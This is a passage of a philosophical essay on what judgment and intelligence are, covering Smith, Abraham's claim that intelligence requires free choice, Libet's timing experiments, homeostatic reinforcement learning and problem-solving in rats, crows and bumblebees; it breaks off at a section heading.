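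The thinker must also be ready to revise its categories. Smith argues that the world doesn't come divided into objects, and that how people divide it depends partly on their interests and projects. Paul Taylor, who works on computing in medicine, repeats one of the book's examples in his London Review of Books review. The islands of Georgian Bay in Ontario have clear edges on a map, but in an aerial photograph that also shows the land under the water, it is hard to say where an island ends or how many there are. Taylor adds that one standard vocabulary for medical records classes arteries as soft tissue, which seems reasonable but makes a bulge in the body's main artery a disorder of soft tissue. A doctor reading the record sees that the category doesn't fit and carries on.

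Finally, a thinker with judgment has to care. Smith borrows a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that such a thinker must "give a damn". A doctor, for example, has to care whether she is right about her patients and have something to lose if she is wrong, but she doesn't have to be fond of them.

Some of these things are easier to test for than others. An assessor can feed an agent an impossible reading and see whether the agent questions it, but a machine can pass that test by following a rule. A car's navigation system may ignore a signal that puts the car 300 metres from where it was a moment ago, because an engineer set a limit on how far the car could plausibly have moved. A test in which the categories themselves are at fault is harder to pass by following a rule, because the engineer would have had to foresee how they would fail. Caring is the hardest to test for,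 because an agent that doesn't care can still check its work carefully if someone has trained it to.

In 2019 Smith thought that no amount of extra data, faster processors or better algorithms would give the learning systems of the day judgment, a view that is now out of date. He described those systems as making shallow inferences from huge numbers of weakly related facts. That description no longer fits the strongest systems, which can find long mathematical proofs where each step depends on the ones before.

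Smith also thought that driving safely in a city takes judgment. Taylor replied in 2021 that careful engineering might produce a car that was safe enough, even if it didn't really know what it was doing. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers in several American cities. Either city driving takes less judgment than Smith thought, or some machines have more judgment than he thought.

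Dumouchel was more cautious that same year. He too said that the machines of the time couldn't judge without a rule, but he attributed this to how people built them and what people wanted from them. Manufacturers don't want machines that reconsider the job. He left open whether someone might one day build a machine that could judge.

A defender of Smith can still say that today's machines only reckon, however well they do it. But that argument now rests almost entirely on whether machines care, and no longer on what they can't do. Smith's account of judgment is useful either way, because an assessor can ask whether a person, animal or machine checks its picture of the world and changes that picture when it proves wrong.

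### Signs of judgment

An agent with judgment will sometimes notice that a rule doesn't fit the case. Suppose the nurses on a ward have to wake every patient at six to take their temperature, and a man who hasn't slept for two nights falls asleep at half past five. A nurse who lets him sleep has probably seen that waking him would do him more harm than good.

She may also just dislike the rule and break it whenever she can. To find out, the assessor can look for a patient who resembles the first in the obvious way but not in the way that matters, such as a woman who also fell asleep at half past five but may be developing an infection after an operation. A nurse with judgment will wake her. A nurse without it can still pass this test by memorising a list of exceptions, so it is best to use a case that is unlikely to be on the list.

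Judgment is also easy to miss. A nurse may see that a patient needs his sleep and wake him anyway, because she thinks the ward is safer if nobody makes exceptions or because she is afraid of losing her job. To an observer, she looks the same as a nurse who never noticed. The assessor can ask her about it afterwards, but Binet and Simon's warning about helping applies here, because asking "Did you think of letting him sleep?" gives her the thought the assessor is looking for.

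Another sign of judgment is that the agent changes its description of the problem. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays high after he is prescribed three drugs. One doctor sees a stubborn case of high blood pressure and adds a fourth. Another asks whether he is taking the tablets, and learns that he stopped weeks ago because they made him dizzy. The second doctor now sees the problem as finding a treatment he can tolerate.

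People fake this by changing only the words. A manager who starts calling a failed project a "learning phase" does nothing differently and expects nothing new. The second doctor's description leads her to do something the first doctor wouldn't, and it could be proved false, for instance by a blood test showing that the patient had been taking the drugs all along.

Assessors often miss a change in how an agent describes a problem because they set problems that are already clearly described. If an exam question begins "A patient with drug-resistant high blood pressure...", the examiner has described the case, and a candidate who doubts the description may lose marks. An expert may also see the problem correctly from the start, leaving no change to observe. It helps to give the agent the raw details, including some misleading ones, and ask what the problem is.

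Agents with judgment also know when to stop. The rule "stop thinking when more thought isn't worth the time" leads back to Kant's regress, because working out what more thought is worth takes more thought. A person trying the MIU puzzle may stop generating strings after a dozen attempts because there is always an I or two left over, which begins to look like more than bad luck.

A programmer can fake judgment about when to stop by telling a computer that is searching for the string MU to give up after 10,000 strings. The computer would stop there even if MU were the next string. An assessor can check whether the stopping point changes when the reasons for stopping change. For example, a doctor may decide against another scan because no result would change the treatment. If a new drug then comes out that works only for patients with a particular scan result, she should order the scan. If she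 orders the same number of scans whatever happens, she is following a habit or a budget rather than using judgment.

Persistence can also hide judgment. Fosbury spent five years on a way of jumping that nobody else used, and someone who watched him for one afternoon early on might have concluded that he didn't know when to give up. The changes he made from one jump to the next were better evidence of his judgment.

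## Whether judgment requires free choice and consciousness

Two people could agree that Fosbury used judgment when he changed his jump and still disagree about whether he could have judged differently. One may think that Fosbury's brain, training and earlier failures fixed what he would try next. Abraham would answer that in that case Fosbury wasn't judging at all. For Abraham, judgment has to be free, which means that prior causes don't fix its outcome.

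### The argument against determinism

Determinism is the view that prior causes fix everything that happens. In his column, Abraham starts from things like flowing water and ends by rejecting determinism.

1. Some things reach correct solutions but have no intelligence at all.
2. Only free judgment separates these things from intelligent people.
3. So nothing is intelligent if prior causes fix what it does.
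4. People are intelligent.
5. So prior causes don't fix everything people do, and determinism is false.

A determinist who accepts step 3 has to conclude that nobody is intelligent, which few determinists want to do. A reader mentioned Haim Sompolinsky, a brain researcher who once taught Abraham and thinks human beings are deterministic. Abraham replied that Sompolinsky is extremely intelligent and had used his free choice to conclude, mistakenly, that he had none.

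In his later lectures, Abraham claims less. He says he has no good arguments for free choice and only wants to show that it is a possible interpretation of the facts. He expects people to adopt this interpretation once they see that it is possible, because he thinks they already believe in free choice.

The argument in the column is suspect because it draws a conclusion about how brains work from how people use a word. Hardly anyone would argue that physicists must be wrong to say a table is mostly empty space because tables are solid and solid things have no gaps. People call a table solid because it supports what is put on it, and they kept doing so after learning about atoms. They would probably also keep calling Einstein intelligent if they learned that his brain was deterministic.

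Abraham answers that anyone who thinks hard about water and the sleeper will find that freedom was always part of what they meant by "intelligent". This answer depends entirely on step 2, and James's test already excludes both cases without any reference to freedom.

### Three kinds of event

Free judgment may not be possible. According to a familiar dilemma, an act is either fixed by its cause or, if it has no cause, happens by chance, and neither seems like judgment.

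Abraham replies that there are three kinds of event, and that the dilemma leaves one of them out.

| Kind of event | Does a prior cause fix it? | Is it for a chosen purpose? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | Yes | No | A stone falls |
| Free | No | Yes | A person phones to arrange a meeting |
| Random | No | No | An atom decays, on the usual reading of quantum theory |

Abraham holds that the purpose has to be one the agent chooses. A student pointed out that Aristotle also explained falling stones by what they were striving for, and Abraham agreed that a stone can't help striving towards the earth. He counts an unchosen purpose like that as just another cause.

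Another student, Shmuel, thought "purpose" was only a different word for "cause". People act for a purpose because something about the present bothers them, he said, and being bothered makes them act. Abraham answered that two people can see the same fault and only one will try to correct it. That doesn't show that nothing caused the difference, since they may differ in temperament or free time. Abraham admitted there could be hidden causes but saw no reason to assume them.

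He is right that the dilemma begs the question. A person who says that every uncaused act is random denies, without argument, that the middle row of the table exists. But describing a third kind of event doesn't explain how one happens. When Shmuel asked what leads a scientist to pick one theory out of all the possible ones, Abraham said that judgment has no causes and that Shmuel shouldn't look for any.

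Abraham applies the same scheme to the MIU puzzle. The idea of counting the I's might occur to a solver by chance, or her brain might produce it mechanically without her noticing. Abraham prefers a third interpretation, in which she judges that this property is more promising than the others. Shmuel objects that she never has a chance to make this judgment, because before the idea comes she has nothing to judge, and once she sees that it works she can't help accepting it.

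There is such a moment if she thinks of several approaches, such as counting the I's or the U's, and has to decide which to try first. Abraham says he doesn't mind if everything after that decision is determined. But the hard part of the puzzle was thinking to count the I's, and she can't have chosen that idea before she had it. If freedom comes in only when she picks from the list, it comes after much of the work that people admire.

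### Two definitions without freedom

Two of Abraham's readers offered definitions that don't mention freedom. Shachar defined intelligence as reaching a threshold of breadth and depth in learning and problem-solving. He said that he and Abraham both drew a line between what is intelligent and what isn't, but that Abraham drew his at something non-physical. Shachar couldn't see why that was better.

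A brain researcher suggested that an intelligent computation predicts the future from a representation much simpler than its input. Abraham claimed that no deterministic definition of intelligence could work, and the researcher answered that Abraham therefore had to prove it. He added that he couldn't define a tiger in terms of atoms either, though he was sure that tigers are made of them. Abraham replied that the burden of proof was on determinists. Since the researcher admitted that he treated people as free in everyday life, Abraham thought he should accept that they are free unless he had a reason not to.

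The researcher's suggestion fails as a complete account of intelligence. In the 1870s Lord Kelvin designed a machine that predicted the tides in a harbour for a year ahead. Few people would call it intelligent, even though it combined a handful of regular cycles, a far simpler representation than the tide records they came from.

It fails Shachar's threshold, though, because it can't learn or solve any other problem. Water and the sleeper's hand fail both requirements. A definition that combined the two requirements would still be vague and might get some cases wrong, but it would exclude water and the sleeper's hand without needing free judgment, which is enough to put step 2 in doubt.

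### Responding to reasons

Compatibilists think that freedom and determinism can both be real. Yudanin (2019) writes in *Animal Choice and Human Freedom* that they give up an absolute power of choice and settle for a more modest freedom to choose between the available alternatives. He complains that the debate often becomes a dispute over definitions, in which nobody explains how living things could have such freedom. The same complaint applies to Abraham, who doesn't say what happens in a brain when someone judges without a cause.

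The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in *Elbow Room* (1984) which kinds of free will are worth wanting. He thought that people want to be able to foresee trouble, avoid it and correct their mistakes, and that a deterministic creature could do all of this. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he discussed two chess programs that play each other on a deterministic computer. If one keeps winning, the explanation has to be something about how they play, such as how far ahead each one looks. Determinism doesn't explain it, because the loser is just as determined.

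John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave a more exact account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their subject was moral responsibility, but the account fits judgment well. They ask whether the process that produced an action responds to reasons, and they divide this responsiveness into two parts.

- *Receptivity* is recognising reasons. The process must do this in a pattern that another person could understand. A doctor who would withhold a drug that killed one patient in ten, but not one that killed one in five, hasn't grasped why deaths matter.
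- *Reactivity* is acting on the reasons one recognises. A doctor who sees that a drug is wrong for the patient and prescribes it out of habit is receptive, but on this occasion she hasn't reacted.

Fischer and Ravizza require a regular pattern of receptivity but much less reactivity, because they want to hold weak-willed people responsible. Someone assessing intelligence might require more of both.

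On this account, a doctor who avoids penicillin because of a rash has used judgment if she would have prescribed it had she learned that the rash had another cause. Abraham instead requires that she could have chosen differently even with the same patient, evidence and thoughts. It is hard to see why this ability would make her a better judge. If the evidence clearly favours one drug, being able to pick the other anyway looks more like a defect.

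Abraham also doubts that a determinist can really deliberate. A reader joked that Sompolinsky, when invited to lecture, must have told himself he had no choice but to accept. Abraham said that a determinist would have no such discussion with himself unless it was itself dictated. A compatibilist would agree that it was dictated. But even if causes fixed every step of Sompolinsky's thinking, it could still matter, because without it he might have given a different answer.

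### Why do able thinkers choose correctly?

Abraham argues that scientists don't pick their theories at random. Infinitely many theories fit the facts known at any time, so one picked at random would almost never survive later experiments. Yet the theories scientists choose survive fairly often, which he takes as a sign of talent.

This is a good argument against chance, but it doesn't exclude a mechanism. Suppose a mathematician faces twenty problems, each with ten possible methods, only one of which works. She would solve about two by choosing at random. If she solves eighteen, something must connect her choices to the methods that work. A brain shaped by long practice could do that. If nothing determines her choices, her success needs some other explanation.

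Abraham's explanation would be her purpose, but a less able colleague who solves two has the same purpose of solving the problems. Purposes may help explain choices between values, as when one person acts for the sake of the environment and another for her family, but they can't explain why only one of two people who want the same answer finds it.

A more promising reply is that causes influence judgment without determining it. Abraham agrees that knowledge and experience improve people's judgment, so he can't think that past events have no effect on it. Perhaps the mathematician's training makes her 90 per cent likely to choose the right method, but whether she does is still up to her.

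The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who believes in free will, showed what is troubling about this in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). He imagined God repeatedly returning the universe to the same state, just before somebody makes a choice. If God did this a hundred times with the mathematician, she might choose correctly in about ninety replays and wrongly in ten. Her ability, effort and purpose are the same in every replay, so they can't explain why she went wrong in those ten, and her mistakes begin to look like luck. Her training explains why she is usually right, and freedom seems to contribute only the chance of a mistake.

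### What freedom adds

A reader called Ariel asked Abraham what free judgment contributes if the quality of someone's thinking depends on the brain. Abraham replied that he accepts the scientific view of the brain's computing capacity and adds only that someone must judge freely to count as intelligent. Suppose two physicists have equally good brains, study the same problems, notice the same errors and reach the same theory, but one chooses freely and the other's choices are determined. On Abraham's view, the first is a genius and the second has no intelligence at all, even though no examination could tell them apart.

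His comparison with a point, which has no length because it has no dimension, doesn't make this easier to accept. One of his students observed that dimension and length are the same sort of thing, since anything with a dimension has a length to measure. Dimension, the condition for having a length, is therefore part of what a ruler measures, whereas a test of problem-solving doesn't measure freedom.

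Abraham answers that freedom determines who gets the credit. If the physicist's brain produced the theory mechanically, he thinks the intelligence belongs to whoever made the brain, just as it belongs to the programmer when a computer solves a problem. But parents don't design their children's brains, and the parents of a great physicist have usually never thought of the theory. Abraham says that evolution isn't intelligent, and that the credit would have to go to whoever made the laws of nature, if anyone did. If nobody did, no intelligence would have produced the theory. Many people will find it easier to accept that the physicist was intelligent.

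Freedom might still matter a great deal for praise and blame. It is harder to argue that intelligence requires it, because people also call others intelligent who did nothing to deserve it. Nobody thinks a child less bright because she didn't choose to be quick at mathematics.

### The conscious calculator

Abraham's position on consciousness seems to have shifted. In 2016 Shachar suggested that consciousness might be part of intelligence. Abraham asked why consciousness should matter if it only observes a mechanical thinking process. He compared Shachar's suggestion to claiming to be an athlete because one enjoys watching basketball on television. Shachar answered that his own self-consciousness took part in his thinking. In his lectures, Abraham says that an intelligent agent must be conscious as well as free.

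The two statements are compatible, because the spectator example shows at most that consciousness isn't sufficient for intelligence, while the lectures say it is necessary. Abraham had already written in the 2016 comments that judgment involves consciousness, but he thought intelligence shouldn't be defined by consciousness. He remarked that legs would be irrelevant even if all intelligent creatures had them.

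But the requirement is hard to apply consistently. Abraham also tells his students that people often unconsciously choose a method for solving a problem. He quotes the rabbinic saying that an insight comes like a lost object, when one's mind is elsewhere, and he wants to count some such insights as judgment. When a student objects that nobody can judge while his mind is elsewhere, Abraham says he isn't sure of that and moves on.

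He could avoid this difficulty by requiring consciousness only of the problem and the solution, not of the steps in between. Jane, Pavese's mathematician, would meet that requirement, because she was conscious of her problem the day before the solution came to her and of the solution when she checked it. Some scientists also distinguish consciousness from judgment. *Action fluency and conscious intention* reports a proposal that several features together make an action voluntary. One is being conscious of the action, and another is being directed at a goal or responsive to reasons.

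### Libet's clock

Abraham introduces the requirement of consciousness through an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) investigated whether people become aware of an intention to move before or after the brain starts preparing the movement.

The researchers recruited six college students and got usable results from five. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen like a fast second hand, once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, the student flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change that comes before voluntary movements. It is too faint to measure reliably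 in a single trial, so the researchers averaged forty movements at a time.

When the students said that they hadn't planned any of the movements, the average timings were roughly these.

- The readiness potential began 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active.
- The students reported feeling the urge to move 200 milliseconds before it.

When the students had planned some of their movements, the readiness potential began about a second before they moved. To test how accurately the students reported the timing of their urges, Libet and colleagues gave them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable moments. On average, the students judged the pulses to have come about 50 milliseconds earlier than they did. Correcting for this error slightly widens the gap between the potential and the urge.

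Haggard and Libet later spelled out the usual interpretation. If the conscious intention comes after the brain has begun to prepare the movement, it is a consequence of brain activity rather than its cause, and conscious free will can't exist. Libet and colleagues were more cautious in the original paper. They thought a person could still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds. They also wrote that their evidence didn't exclude conscious control of actions that people deliberate about first.

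That second qualification matters more for judgment. The students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, so they had nothing to judge. Abraham likewise says that they were picking, not choosing. *The performance of mind* adds that they had consciously decided to flex a finger before the potential began. Only their awareness of exactly when they would do it came late.

Later researchers have also questioned whether the readiness potential shows a decision at all. According to *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, it may come from random fluctuations in brain activity that build up until they cross a threshold, and the decision happens only then. Similarly, if you averaged films of the few seconds before each wave came over a sea wall, you would see the water rise steadily. Selecting only the moments when the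 water happened to get high would make the rise look as if something had started it on purpose.

Libet and colleagues had considered a threshold model, but objected that something would still have to trigger the build-up when the readiness potential began. If the fluctuations are continuous, no trigger is needed, because the averaging produces the apparent beginning. But the evidence for the newer model is so far only indirect.

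Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) found in *Probing for intentions* that the early part of the potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. This is evidence against defending conscious control by suggesting that the students were dimly aware of their preparation before they reported it, but it doesn't show that the early activity was a decision.

Some evidence seems to favour the usual interpretation. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* cites findings that brain activity encodes the outcome of a decision at least seven to ten seconds before the person is conscious of it. In the best-known study of this kind, by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues in 2008, brain scans predicted which of two buttons people would press with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That accuracy suggests the early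 activity reflects a leaning more than a settled decision.

Uri Maoz and colleagues came closer to testing judgment in a 2019 paper, *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They asked people to choose between two charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity got a donation, and in others both received the same amount regardless. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that did. So Libet's result may not apply to decisions that people have reasons for.

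None of this shows that such decisions are free, since other brain activity could determine them. It also doesn't undermine Abraham's claim that judgment requires consciousness, because he never based that claim on Libet's timings. Some people say that Libet's students might have decided freely but unconsciously before the potential began. Abraham replies that they might have, but that this wouldn't be judgment, because a person who judges has to know what she is weighing. That is a claim about what "judgment" means, and measuring brain activity can't settle it.

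### Leaving free will unsettled

An assessor can't replay a decision under identical conditions, so she can never observe the freedom Abraham requires. She can assume, as Abraham does, that other people have it, or she can leave the question open. Either way she will rank people in the same order, because Abraham ranks them by how well they solve problems.

She can observe whether an agent responds to reasons. One part of the test is to change something relevant, as with the footballer's limping teammate. The other is to change something that should make no difference. A doctor choosing a drug, for example, should take account of a patient's kidney disease but not the patient's surname. A believer in free will and a determinist can both use this test. They will disagree about what went on inside the doctor, but they can still agree about whether the doctor took the kidney disease into account.

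Unpredictability is not a reliable sign of freedom. A thermostat that ignored the temperature at random would be unpredictable, but it would only be a worse thermostat. People with good judgment are often easy to predict. For example, a colleague who knows a doctor well might be able to say in advance that she will ask about a patient's kidneys.

Free will does affect the verdict if the assessor wants to deny that an agent exercises judgment solely because prior causes fix what it does. She then has to believe that prior causes don't fix what people do, and she should say that her verdict depends on this belief. If she won't commit to this belief, she needs another reason, such as that the agent keeps making the same choice after the reasons for it have gone.

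## Agents whose goals come from bodily needs

In 1982 the sailor Steven Callahan lost his boat in the Atlantic and drifted for 76 days in an inflatable raft. He had solar stills, which use sunlight to make drinking water from seawater, but he had to work out for himself how to keep them running. He didn't choose his goal, which came from thirst, but most people would call the way he pursued it intelligent.

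Under the goal definition, the man's success with the stills doesn't count as intelligence, because he didn't choose the goal of surviving. Defenders of the definition could follow Kant and say that he adopted survival as his end when he might have given up. But then his intelligence lay in deciding to live, not in getting the stills to work. A man who decided just as firmly but died of thirst because he never understood his still would have shown just as much intelligence.

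Cooking, farming, building and a good deal of medicine also begin with needs that nobody chose. If intelligence lies in choosing goals, animals would count as even less intelligent, because hunger, thirst, cold and danger determine most of what they do. They do have some other goals. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, mention monkeys that spent long periods solving complex puzzles without any outside reward. But presumably the monkeys didn't choose to be curious either.

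The judgment definition can credit Callahan with intelligence, because a need determines what is lacking but not what to do about it. Some needs leave more to decide than others. Someone who can't breathe has almost nothing to decide. A cold traveller shivers without deciding to, but she can also put on her coat, ask for a blanket or try to light a fire with damp wood. Hunger doesn't even determine what would count as a good dinner, so she may have to specify her goal as well as find a way to reach it.

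A student asked Abraham about an addict whose craving controls him. Abraham answered that the addict can't choose whether to want the drug but still exercises judgment about the most efficient way to get it. Another student suggested that an intelligent agent must also decide what its problem is. Abraham replied that the addict's problem came from his body, and that he didn't care whether an agent chose its goals or the means of reaching them, as long as it chose something.

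Wang takes a similar view in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, where he calls innate drives "original goals" and the goals an agent derives from them "derivative" ones. A purely instinctive system follows fixed steps from a need to an action, but an intelligent system can meet the same need in different ways as circumstances change. James's frog did this when it swam down to find a way to the surface.

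### A model of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out mathematically what a bodily need does to an agent that learns. They start from a set point, the ideal level of some bodily quantity such as temperature or blood sugar. The agent's drive is its distance from the set point, and the reward from a meal is the amount by which the meal reduces the drive. With a single quantity, the simplest version is

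drive = |set point − state|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose that the set point is 100 and a meal adds 30.

| State before | State after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 60 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 85 | 115 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 95 | 125 | 5 | 25 | −20 |

The same meal gives a reward of 30 to a hungry animal but punishes one that is nearly full. In Legg and Hutter's formula the environment provides the reward, whereas here it provides only the food, and the animal's body determines how rewarding that food is.

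This version has an obvious fault, because the meal is worth the same at 50 as at 60, whereas real animals value food more the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula corrects this and covers several needs at once:

drive = (Σ |set point − state|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the bodily quantities, and n is larger than m. If n is 4 and m is 2, the meal is worth 1,500 to an animal at 60 and 2,100 to one at 50. One need can also change the value of meeting another. If the animal at 60 is also very thirsty, with its water 50 below the set point, the same meal is worth only about 466.

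Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent that collects as much reward as it can will keep its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it counts later rewards for less. Without this discounting, the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. An agent that goes from 60 to 90 and stays there earns 30. An agent that first sinks to 20, close to starvation, and then climbs to 90 earns −40 and then 70, also a total of 30. If rewards count for 10 per cent less at the second step, the dangerous route earns only 23.

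The agent can't choose a set point other than 100, but the formulas don't specify how to reach it. Keramati and Gutkin criticize older models of bodily regulation for stopping at a command like "go eat" without explaining how an animal turns it into a strategy for an uncertain world. In their model, the agent learns from its rewards which actions work, and can learn to act before a need arises. They apply the model to an experiment in which animals got a signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell less and less, and after eight days it hardly fell at all. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent could either warm itself at the signal or do nothing, and it learned to warm itself.

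This kind of learning doesn't have to involve judgment. In the version of the model that Keramati and Gutkin illustrate, the agent keeps a running score for each action and favours those with high scores. It would keep pressing a lever for food that had become worthless until bad experiences lowered that action's score.

### Rats that no longer want the food

A rat that presses a lever because it wants the pellets looks just like a rat that presses out of habit. In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell them apart, by making the pellets worthless and then checking whether the rats still pressed the lever.

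1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also got another kind free, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters gave half the design's rats, the experimental group, an aversion to the food they had worked for. They gave the control group an aversion to the free food.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but no food came.

In both experiments, the rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed less than the rats that had come to dislike the free food. If pressing had been only a habit, the two groups would have pressed equally.

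Withholding food in the last step is essential. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have pressed, tasted something nasty and learned to stop, as the agent with the running scores would. The control rats had been just as ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversion to the free food was about as strong, so illness alone doesn't explain why the experimental group pressed less.

The rats made a simple choice of means by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. However, rats in such experiments usually keep pressing at a reduced rate, so the pressing may be partly a choice and partly a habit.

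Practice can turn the choice into a habit. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed less after the food lost its value if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. In the more recent *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers went with which signal. An injection then put some of them off the sugar pellets. These rats still chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as rats that still liked the pellets, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. They pressed less only when pellets arrived again.

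According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a habit is something an animal does without having the goal in mind, but a change of surroundings can make the animal act with the goal in mind again. An animal that fails a test of goal-directed behavior in a familiar cage may therefore pass it somewhere else.

Even goal-directed rats are less flexible than the 1981 result suggests. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry did not detectably change how much they pressed a lever for food pellets in a test without food, unless they had already eaten those pellets when they weren't hungry. The rats seem to have to learn by eating that food is worth less to them when they are full.

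*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports a similar result with illness. Sixteen thirsty rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get sugar water. Eight received an injection that made them ill straight after their only session with the sugar water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again since their illness also cut back on the first action.

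The rats' behavior depends on what the outcome is worth to them, but they may have to experience the outcome again before they can use its new value in the earlier steps of a plan. Similarly, a man who fell ill after eating oysters might keep walking to the oyster bar and hesitate at the door, and stop setting out only after he had tasted another oyster.

### A sudden craving for salt

A new need can change what an animal wants much faster than it changes the animal's plans. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid out of the wall just before a tube put water three times as salty as the sea into their mouths. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away when the salt lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

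The experimenters then gave the rats injections that made their bodies respond as if they were badly short of sodium. The rats had never been in this state before, so they had never tasted the salty water while in it. The next day, the first time the salt lever appeared, they went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They showed no new interest in a third lever that predicted nothing. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction.

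In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the same salt had moved the rats away from a set point before and would now move them towards one. The experiment is a very clear case of a body setting a goal, but it is not evidence that the rats chose a means. The salt had always come after the lever appeared, whatever the rats did, so chewing the lever was not a way to get it. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which newly salt-hungry rats failed to take actions that would have brought them salt until they had tasted it again. They also cite one in which such rats did press more on a lever that had been paired with salt. They suggest that the pull of a cue, such as a lever or a smell, is what changes at once.

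An assessor who saw a rat run to the lever might easily assume the rat had reasoned that it needed salt and that the lever signalled salt. To test this, the assessor would have to make running to the lever the wrong way to get salt.

### Crows with tools and bees with a ball

New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, and researchers have tested them on problems where they need one tool to get another. For example, a crow might use a stick to free a stone, then use the stone to free a piece of meat. A crow could solve such a problem without planning if each object it saw prompted the next move. To prevent this, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, put each stage out of sight of the others. They also added distractions. In some problems another apparatus held a useless tool, and in others a useful tool sat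 in an apparatus that didn't work.

After looking around, many of the crows completed the whole sequence without a mistake, National Geographic reported. To do this, a crow at the first stage had to remember the later stages and pick the tool that would be useful there. A crow with the rule "pick up any tool you see" would have picked up the useless one. Gruber and colleagues conclude that the crows planned several actions ahead. In another experiment, eight crows were given pieces that were too short to reach some food. Four of them joined pieces into longer tools, depending on where the food was.

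The crows wanted to eat, a goal as ordinary as the rats'. But their actions depended on more facts, including facts about things they couldn't see at the time. This is considerably better evidence of judgment than the lever-pressing, although a sceptic can reply that wild crows use sticks anyway and that evolution may partly explain the behaviour.

That reply is harder to make about bumblebees. In June 2026 Akshaye Bhambore and colleagues published an insect version of a famous test in which chimpanzees moved boxes to reach a hanging banana. According to the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, the bees had learned that a blue ring held sugar and that a polystyrene ball could move, but they had never used the ball to reach anything. The experimenters then put the ring on the ceiling of a chamber, where a bee couldn't reach it by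 flying or stretching. A bee could get the sugar by rolling the ball under the ring and climbing on top.

Nearly 75 per cent of the bees that knew about both the ring and the ball solved the problem, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly*. The researcher Olli Loukola told Courthouse News that he had expected 15 to 20 per cent. Bees that knew about only one of the objects, or neither, did worse. When a wall hid the ring from view, 16 of 22 bees still got the ball through an opening and into place.

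The experimenters scored some bees as failures even though they got the sugar by hanging from the ceiling and drinking. The experimenters counted only one means of reaching that goal, and these bees used another that nobody had planned for, which is itself good evidence of flexibility.

Loukola says he isn't claiming bees think like humans. Bhambore wants to find out whether the bees understand that one object will work and another won't. Gruber's crows had to tell useful tools from useless ones, but nobody has yet shown that these bees can do the same with balls.

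### Abraham's doubts about animals

Abraham read his students an account of the bees but wasn't persuaded that they were intelligent. In it, the ring was in one of two hidden places, and 23 of 30 bees took the ball to the right one at the first attempt. Bees that guessed would do that well in only about one in 380 experiments. Abraham didn't dispute the result or object to measuring a bee's abilities, as people do with computer programs, but he said it was far more plausible that the bee was "some kind of machine". He added that he wasn't sure bees lacked intelligence, but that solving problems didn't show they had it.

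A student described a cat stalking a pigeon in the street. When something disturbed the cat, it stopped, waited and then sprang. The student said that surely anyone would say it was thinking. Abraham called this a question nobody can answer, because a cat might be programmed even for a process that complicated. If it was, the cat didn't really hesitate, whatever it felt. A reader of Abraham's website asked about Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned signs from American Sign Language. Abraham answered in *Animals and Intelligence* that she was intelligent if she had free judgment and not otherwise.

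So where Abraham excludes animals, it is because he doubts that they judge freely, not because their goals come from their bodies. The addict's goal also comes from his body, and Abraham counts him as intelligent. But to an observer, the addict and the cat act in much the same way, each adjusting its behaviour to get what it craves. Abraham assumes that the addict does this freely and leaves open whether the cat does, though nothing in their behaviour accounts for the difference.

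Abraham takes himself to be free and other people to be like him, so he has a reason to count them as free too. A chimpanzee is like him in many ways and a bee in very few, so it makes sense that he is less sure about some animals than others. But likeness gives an assessor no way to settle a disputed case, whereas the test of responding to reasons works on a cat as well as on a doctor. Someone who accepts Abraham's definition can say that the animals that pass this test are intelligent if they are free.

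### The wanton and the hunger striker

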